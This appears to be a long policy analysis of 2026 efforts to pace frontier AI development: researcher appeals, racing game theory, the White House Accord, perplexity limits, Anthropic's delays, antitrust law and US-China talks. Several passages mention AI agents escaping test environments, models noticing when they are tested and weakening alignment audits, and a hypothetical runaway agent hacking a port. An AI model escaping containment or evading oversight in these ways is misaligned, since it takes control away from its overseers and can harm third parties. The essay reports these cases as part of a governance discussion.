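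They also disagreed about who should be in charge. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new powers would not be "expansive or excessive". Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the US to keep its lead in AI, but an anonymous colleague wanted an effort not tied to any one country. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power, and wanted people to start work early to avoid this.

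Commenters even meant different things by "slow down." Ball meant a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still faster than today's. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to shift more effort to safety research without slowing research overall. These people could all support a study of how to pace AI development, but a proposal to limit training next month would probably divide them. The commenters chose to explain themselves, so we can't tell how common each view was among the rest.

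### Criticism from both sides

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, thought the appeal was progress but far too mild. Mowshowitz reproduced his criticism clause by clause and answered it.

| Wording | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| "that outcome is not guaranteed" | Experts argue over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Engineers would close a bridge that dangerous. | Agrees that this is the weakest sentence |
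| "To realize AI's potential" | It presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care | Agrees in part, but finds Soares too harsh |
| "address emerging risks" | Readers will think of current break-ins, while signatories may mean the end of humanity | The ambiguity is deliberate and sensible |
| "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | Neither would hold back a self-improving superintelligence | Both are necessary, even if they are not enough |
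| "Building on work already underway" | It pretends that companies have the problem under control | It is there to appeal to the White House |

Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop" before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that version but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. Some of those who signed shared part of Soares's complaint. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, for example, signed even though he thought there was roughly a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction and cared more about preventing that than about realising AI's potential.

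They disagree about what the text is for. Ambiguity helps if the aim is to get a government to start work on tools that many different people want. But it is harmful if the aim is to tell the public how worried AI researchers are, because readers can't tell whether a signatory fears more hacking or human extinction.

Critics from the other side doubted that the appeal was needed or sincere. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected regulatory capture. Zuckerberg said on the day the appeal was published that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values", although his company's chief scientist had signed it.

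O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google who signed, answered some of these objections in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He believes that everyone he knows on the list is sincere. He accepts that an agreement with China would be very difficult and would need verification, but thinks controlling AI is as much in China's interest as in America's. He also argues that the leading Chinese companies are easier to trust because they publish their models, and outsiders would notice if they stopped. The last argument is weak, because a company could keep publishing some models while hiding a better one.

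Sinofsky's objection is stronger than it sounds, because some signatories run companies or lead research in them and could slow part of that work right away. Competition makes it reasonable for them to appeal to government, but an executive gives up much less by signing an appeal than by delaying work. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signatories are concerned, but weaker evidence of what they would give up.

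### Why a public signature matters

A survey can show that many people privately want to slow down, but they may still do nothing. Suppose three senior researchers at rival companies have each seen such a survey. None knows whether the other two have seen it or would publicly support a slowdown. Each stays quiet for fear of speaking out alone, and the others may take that silence for disagreement.

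If all three sign the same public statement, they can see each other's names, and their concern becomes common knowledge. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The organisers of both the extinction statement and the superintelligence petition gave this as an aim. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave it as his reason for signing the July appeal. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the US, China and the various companies see that the others also want to slow down.

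Whether he is right depends on the incentives. Suppose two companies each gain 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race and 0 if they slow down alone. If racing alone gains a company 3, it should slow down whenever

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

where p is the chance that its rival will slow down too. This is true if p is above two-thirds. Public commitments can raise p enough to change what both companies do, even though neither has changed its mind about AI. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

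If racing alone gains a company 5 instead, it should race no matter what its rival does. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and common knowledge of everyone's good intentions can't solve it. The companies would need penalties or rewards that change the payoffs. Most descriptions of the AI race assume a prisoner's dilemma, but the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that AI has become so dangerous that racing is no longer rational for anyone, and that one company's decision to stop would make it easier for others to follow. He accepts that this depends on how dangerous the situation is, so companies that disagree about the danger may also disagree about whether they face a prisoner's dilemma.

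Anonymous signatures add to the total, but they help less than named ones because a colleague deciding whether to speak up can't see who would offer support. On 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names.

Public statements can also shape opinion in ways their supporters don't want. Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but welcomed it, which he later decided was a mistake. For years, opponents used the letter to mock anyone who warned about future AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. Sanders's letter soon quoted the July signatories' warning of a "real risk" that AI would advance beyond human control, and demanded an immediate pause, which they had deliberately not requested.

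Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and in September several of them began making pledges of their own.

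## Getting rival companies to keep to a common pace

The companies that made these pledges kept building more capable models. If they face a prisoner's dilemma, good intentions alone won't slow them down. A simple example shows how penalties and trust could help, and what the agreements proposed since September lack.

### Why companies race when they would rather not

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pace their work or race. The first number in each pair is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

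| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced.

Now suppose that outsiders check the companies, and that a company racing against a rival that paces faces an expected penalty of 2. A 40% chance of getting caught and losing 5 would be enough. Racing against a pacing rival is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than 3. But racing against a rival that also races is still worth 1, compared with 0 for pacing. If p is the chance that the rival will pace, a company should pace when

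3p ≥ 2p + (1 − p)

which is true if p is at least one half.

A common pace therefore requires both verification and trust. Without a penalty, a company should race even if it is certain that its rival will pace. Even with the penalty, it should race if it has little trust in its rival. If it gives its rival a 30% chance of pacing, for example, it expects 0.9 from pacing and 1.3 from racing.

Stronger checks can partly make up for weak trust. In this example, a penalty of k makes pacing worthwhile if a company's confidence p that its rival will also pace is at least 1 ÷ k. A penalty of 4 therefore lowers the confidence needed to 25%, and a penalty below 1 never works. A law could remove the need for trust altogether. If a regulator fined every company that raced, including those whose rivals were also racing, a penalty of 2 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did.

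Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. Suppose a company has four rivals that decide independently, and a common pace works only if all of them keep to it. Each rival must then be about 84% likely to keep to it for there to be a 50% chance that all four will.

Companies also compete repeatedly, because each releases one model after another. If A races this time, B can race from then on. A gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so it should keep pacing if it gives each round at least a third as much weight as the one before. This threat of retaliation works without a regulator, but B has to notice that A raced, and A has to believe there will be later rounds. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear retaliation.

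### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification. Because they have ongoing access similar to an employee's, they might notice a training run that the company left out of its reports, which an auditor who visits by appointment could easily miss. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September. OpenAI has some too, though Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (2026), called them "somewhat embedded".

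Companies may pick the most lenient evaluator, a practice known as "evaluator shopping". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises rules that Anthropic proposed in June to deal with this. Every developer would need an outside evaluator that was financially independent of it, and a system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies. Assignment matters more than the ban on financial ties, because an evaluator that a company pays already has a financial tie to it, but can criticise the company more easily if the company can't replace it.

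Evaluators also have to report their findings outside the company they work in. Reporting only to the company may help it correct its mistakes, but it won't make rivals any more confident that the company is keeping to the common pace. An evaluator could publish only whether the company had kept to an agreed limit, without revealing how it trains its models. That would protect most trade secrets and still give rivals the information they need.

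### The White House Accord

Six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

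1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives the reports of the internal and external auditors.

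Companies should also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

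No regulator can enforce any of this, because the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. The administration is in no hurry to do so; the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A company that publicly claimed an audit it never had might be sued for deceiving investors or customers, but the lawsuit wouldn't penalize it for racing.

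The four layers also don't limit the pace of development. A company could have excellent controls and still train its next model as fast as it liked. Because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, a company with undemanding controls could pass. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals learn little from them unless the company shares them.

The companies can still use the regular meetings on standards under the Accord to work out a common limit. Sam Altman cited these meetings in November when he backed OpenAI's proposal for such a limit.

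### OpenAI's limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist made the proposal on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss for that token is

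loss = −ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the model gave the right token a 50% chance, and 2.3 nats if it gave only 10%. The average loss per token is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power, with lower scores being better.

Following a proof helps in predicting its last line well, so predicting text is a broader skill than it may sound. Pachocki thinks most methods used in AI development just harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor on a huge amount of text.

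OpenAI published its models' scores to support the proposal. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Along the way, the models became able to converse fluently, later to do expert-level cybersecurity work, and most recently to produce results on open problems in mathematics.

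Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, and today's methods of auditing alignment to work less well. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

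Pachocki wanted this conditional commitment soon. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he wrote that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, so capabilities might start to improve faster than monitoring. But he did not propose a number for the first limit or a date for it to take effect.

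### Why scores per token mislead

Developers split text into tokens differently, and this changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character text equally well, with a total loss of 160 nats each, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250.

| | Model with longer tokens | Model with shorter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 160 nats | 160 nats |
| Tokens | 200 | 250 |
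| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Characters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss per character | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If the limit were 0.70 per token, the model with shorter tokens would already have crossed it, while the other would not yet have reached it. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference.

The problem affects the two companies most involved. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out within hours, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Davidmanheim still thought that a company proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

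The arithmetic is easy, but agreeing on which text to use is harder. Every company would have to test its models on the same text, and none could have trained on it, since a model is much better at predicting text it has already seen. A company that trained heavily on computer code would also do well on code and perhaps worse on novels. Someone would have to keep the text secret and run it through each company's unreleased models. Embedded evaluators could do that, which is one reason these proposals are more useful together.

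### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions, reason at length and act as an agent, can make the model far more capable without improving its perplexity score. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models had improved enormously, almost entirely through post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that improvement.

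In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the same effect in open-weight models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers who reached the cap would presumably put more money and staff into post-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models of companies such as OpenAI.

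Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised two further problems. A developer could probably worsen a model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities the developer cares about, for instance by making the model bad at predicting text that no customer needs. Researchers could also keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump once it ended or someone stole the methods. He would prefer caps on computing power or, as a second choice, delays before companies use new models.

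Davidmanheim agreed that limits on pretraining alone are not enough, but thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most other measures. A member of METR, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, considered perplexity a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing power.

Perplexity looks useful as an early warning, but it would leave too much progress unrestricted if it were the only limit. Pachocki also called for other measurements. Publishing scores may do more to build trust than to limit progress. If every developer published them, each could see whether its rivals had suddenly moved ahead. OpenAI published first, which gave competitors a clearer view of its position, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capabilities,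 but according to Mowshowitz it has not named a specific alternative measure.

### Anthropic's wait, delay and proposed law

Anthropic's proposals are mostly about time. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei suggested five principles for legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the 60–90 day wait. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes Anthropic's own 14-day version as experimental.

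Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half of its lead.

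This is better evidence of commitment than a signature, but outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, though an embedded evaluator could. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, and work on existing models could continue during the delay.

OpenAI also held back on its own. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. In the two-company example, a company never gains by slowing down alone. But companies also care about what an accident would do to them, and about their reputation with staff and customers. These motives may be strong enough for a pause of a few weeks, but they are much less likely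 to make a company give up its whole lead.

### OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence

On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a broader version of Pachocki's idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They start from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future by building it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

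One proposal has two principles. The first is that limits on how far AI may surpass people can loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Tying the threshold to monitoring is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on developers and relies on something researchers can test now. But, as Constantin reported, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that didn't. And if a company promises never to build superintelligence without control but decides for itself whether it has control, the promise restrains it only as much as its own judgement does.

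### Where the companies agree and differ

Anthropic and OpenAI both want outsiders to examine unreleased models, and both think safeguards should come before the next large increase in capabilities. Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when he wrote about the need for shared safety measures. The two companies differ on what to limit and how to enforce the limits.

| | White House Accord | Anthropic | OpenAI |
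|---|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | Nothing about pace | How soon developers may use new models for AI research, and the overall rate of progress | How capable models may become |
| Threshold | None | A wait of 60–90 days after a large increase in capabilities | Not set, but based on perplexity, other measurements and whether people can monitor models |
| Role of law | Voluntary, perhaps law later | Compulsory by law, with voluntary steps first | Shared standards, with a federal framework that overrides state laws |
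| Who checks | Internal teams, an outside auditor and the board | Embedded evaluators and a government agency | Not stated in November |
| Penalty | None | Civil penalties for false statements and a power to block risky models | Not stated in November |

The entries for Anthropic combine Amodei's essay with the framework the company published in June. In the framework, Anthropic called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder reported that the company also wanted developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, and would accept federal law overriding state law only if the federal law was at least as strict.

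OpenAI published its own framework for legislation eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's framework, found that it described how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds or institutions for assessing companies. The November proposals partly supply a measurement method, but the thresholds and institutions still need detail. If Congress overrode state laws first, states could lose the power to enforce their own rules before a replacement system existed.

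The companies also have different attitudes to automated AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. Anthropic wants the law to slow that loop down. The two positions may be compatible, since neither company says it wants AI to improve itself without people. But a 90-day wait would delay one of OpenAI's main projects, while a perplexity limit would let the company keep automating research as long as its models stayed within the limit.

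Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord, but the November proposals came only from Anthropic and OpenAI. So the companies broadly agree on auditing, but support for a limit on progress is much narrower. Anthropic and OpenAI could narrow their differences by combining their two approaches, with a wait that starts when a model crosses an agreed score and gets longer if evaluators can't monitor the model. Each company would keep the part it cares about most, and post-training would no longer be entirely exempt, because the wait would apply to how the company uses the finished model.

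### Could antitrust law forbid a common pace?

A private agreement to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, as illegal whatever their effects. They weigh the benefits and harms of other agreements, including most technical standards. Companies can face large fines, executives can go to prison, and injured customers or competitors can sue for three times their losses.

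If rival companies promised each other not to train better models, a court might treat the promise as an agreement to limit output. The companies would say that it was a safety standard, but that defence has failed before. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court held that a group can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Much of the case for pacing AI rests on a similar argument, that competition makes companies careless.

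Trump's signature on the Accord doesn't necessarily protect the companies either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices high, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by federal officials gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

The legal risk depends on what companies do:

- **Acting alone.** Anthropic can delay its own training lawfully, because no agreement is involved. Inviting rivals to follow is a little riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive had in effect offered a competitor a truce in a price war during a call with investors.
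- **Asking for a law.** Companies may generally lobby together for legislation, even if it would reduce competition among them.
- **Sharing safety information.** Companies can usually exchange test methods and incident reports. Detailed scores for unreleased models are more sensitive, because the openness that lets rivals trust each other also makes it easier for them to collude.
- **Agreeing on a limit.** This carries the most risk, and it is the measure that companies can least do separately.

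The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge their plan under antitrust law, though this doesn't stop private lawsuits. Congress could grant an exemption. In 2020 the federal government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic with some protection from antitrust claims. The simplest option would be a law that imposed the limit directly, because companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other. If the law penalised every company that broke the limit, they wouldn't need to trust each other either.

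A good argument against a broad exemption is that antitrust law exists partly because established companies often have respectable reasons for wanting less competition, and a licence to plan the future of AI together would be valuable to them. A narrower exemption could expire after a year or two, exclude any discussion of prices or customers and require a government official to attend the meetings. Much of the work needs no exemption at all, as Altman conceded in September. A company that cites antitrust law to justify not admitting evaluators is making an excuse.

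### Companies outside the group

Even a lawful agreement could fail if some companies didn't join. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, are not among the Accord's six signatories. A company outside a common limit could attract customers who wanted the most capable model, researchers who disliked waiting and investors who expected it to take the lead. In terms of the two-company example, the payoffs of the companies that kept the agreement would fall from 3 towards 0.

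A federal law could bind all developers in the United States if it covered companies that are catching up as well as the current leaders. A revenue threshold like California's could miss some of them, because a well-funded new company can train a frontier model before it earns much. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although international coordination comes first in the group's own long-term plan.

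Foreign developers limit how long a national agreement can last. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the American companies halved their speed and the Chinese companies kept theirs, that lead would last 12 to 24 months, giving researchers an extra 6 to 12 months. If the Americans stopped completely, the lead would run out in 6 to 12 months, and researchers would gain the same amount of time. However the companies spread the delay, they can't gain more time than their initial lead, which is at most the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks researchers could use well.

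This estimate may be too pessimistic, because companies that are behind learn from those in front. If the leaders released fewer models, their followers would have less to copy and might slow down too. The estimate could also be too optimistic. Axios reported in the summer that open-weight Chinese models were closing the gap, and a thief who stole an American model's weights could close it overnight. Anthropic's decision to spend part of its six weeks on security is therefore relevant to pacing, since a company that can't protect its models can't rely on its lead. To slow down for longer than the lead allows, American companies would need Chinese developers to slow down too, and neither an agreement among American executives nor an act of Congress can bind those developers.

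## Getting rival governments to agree

Only the Chinese government can make Chinese developers slow down, so a long slowdown needs China's agreement as well as the US's. Governments have signed joint statements on AI since 2023, but they required very little. In September 2026 the US and China made modest promises to hold a regular dialogue and have a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

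### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The US and China both signed. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and left each country to make its own rules. Three more summits followed.

| Summit | What governments endorsed | Who signed and who didn't |
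|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should assess the risks together | All 28 countries present and the EU signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers would work out thresholds at which the risks of a model become severe | 27 countries and the EU signed; China took part but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be inclusive and sustainable, and reach poorer countries | About 60 signed, including China; the US and Britain refused |
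| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation to spread the benefits of AI | More than 80 signed, including the US, Britain and China |

The ministers in Seoul hoped to have their thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contains none.

The US and Britain had almost opposite complaints about the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry and warned them against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Adding detail to satisfy Britain would probably have made the statement even less acceptable to the US.

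Governments could all sign in New Delhi because the commitments were voluntary. Even so, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI there, and that month the US voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel. The Trump administration is willing to discuss AI with other governments, but it opposes any international body with power over American developers. It is therefore much more likely to make a deal directly with Beijing than to join a treaty organisation.

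### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, the first under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). President Biden's officials had held one round in Geneva two years earlier. Xi made a state visit to the US from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government published its own account of the results.

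The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

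The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) makes the same two promises about AI but calls it "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, yet the Chinese list still refers to AI. The difference matters little as long as both governments mean AI in general. They will find it harder to define an incident. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text doesn't try to define one.

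The two governments announced no limit on AI development, no common test for new models and no change to American chip controls. Kratsios wrote afterwards that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What an incident channel could do

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Investigators trace the attack to the US. If the US government hasn't contacted China, China may reasonably conclude that the attack was an American military operation, and retaliate. A quick message saying that a private company has lost control of an agent, and listing the network addresses the agent is using, could prevent that.

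Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two powers set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a missile launch is much easier to recognise than an AI incident. Before the summit, the US had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, and the two governments could have very different views of which incidents do.

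EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

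A channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Reporting an incident also has drawbacks, because a government that admits to an escape reveals that one of its companies has a model capable of escaping. It will probably send an alert when it fears retaliation more than embarrassment, which is most likely when the other side would discover the incident anyway. Near misses may go unreported, even though both countries could learn from them. A government could also abuse the channel by blaming a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. To be believed, a government sending an alert might have to hand over records of what the agent did, which could reveal a lot about the model.

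These are reasons to settle the details of a channel soon, not to do without one. A channel requires very few resources, and it could be valuable even if the two governments agree on nothing else.

### Chip controls and Qiushi's warning

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new limits extend to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

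China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few as they tried to develop their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. He also said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders were friendly in public, but the disputes over chips and export controls remained. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs among the threats to the détente.

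The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on LessWrong.

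The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss loss of control openly, because the Party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to its own members. It is weaker evidence of what China would accept in a negotiation. Two months earlier, Chinese state media had dismissed an AI slowdown as American containment. An official in Beijing could agree with both the essay and the state media if he thought the danger was real and that Americans were using it to stay ahead.

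Amodei wants the US to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and welcomes the incident channel. The controls protect the American lead, and may also make China more willing to accept limits if it doesn't expect to win. But they also make cooperation harder. If Chinese leaders think the US will restrict their chips whatever they do, they gain nothing by agreeing to inspections. And as China replaces Nvidia's chips with its own, the US will know less about where Chinese computing power is.

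The US could instead offer to license better chips in return for checks on how Chinese companies use them. That would give China a reason to accept verification, but if the deal collapsed, China would keep the chips. The offer is therefore safest for chips that an outsider can monitor or that will soon be obsolete.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

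### Amodei's order of difficulty

In Amodei's September plan, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can while taking the problem of verification seriously. He expects rival governments to agree most easily to ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses of AI, less easily to require tests before release, and least easily to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

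| Agreement | What the rivals share | What they would have to check | What a cheater gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses | Fear of terrorists with biological weapons, or of a war that no human chose | Safeguards in released models; how armed forces make decisions | Very little from helping terrorists, possibly a lot from faster weapons |
| Tests before release | Fear of accidents that spread across borders | Whether a company tested the model it actually released | A few weeks of sales |
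| Speed limit on self-improvement | Fear of losing control | What companies do inside their own data centres | Months of extra progress, perhaps a permanent lead |

**Narrow bans.** In May, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. China's list of the September results doesn't mention such a protocol. A ban of this kind should still be achievable, because an engineered epidemic would spread across borders. Each country could also check part of the other's compliance without permission, by trying to get dangerous help from its public models.

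Governments find it harder to agree to bans on their own actions. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports only that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

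Even if both leaders meant the same thing, they would still have to agree on what counts as a "major" operation and how much a human must do. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour is involved, but he has only about 18 seconds for each. An inspector could not easily tell whether a command system would wait for that officer's approval in a war. A military that secretly removed the human might gain valuable speed, but it would also face a greater risk of an error starting a war.

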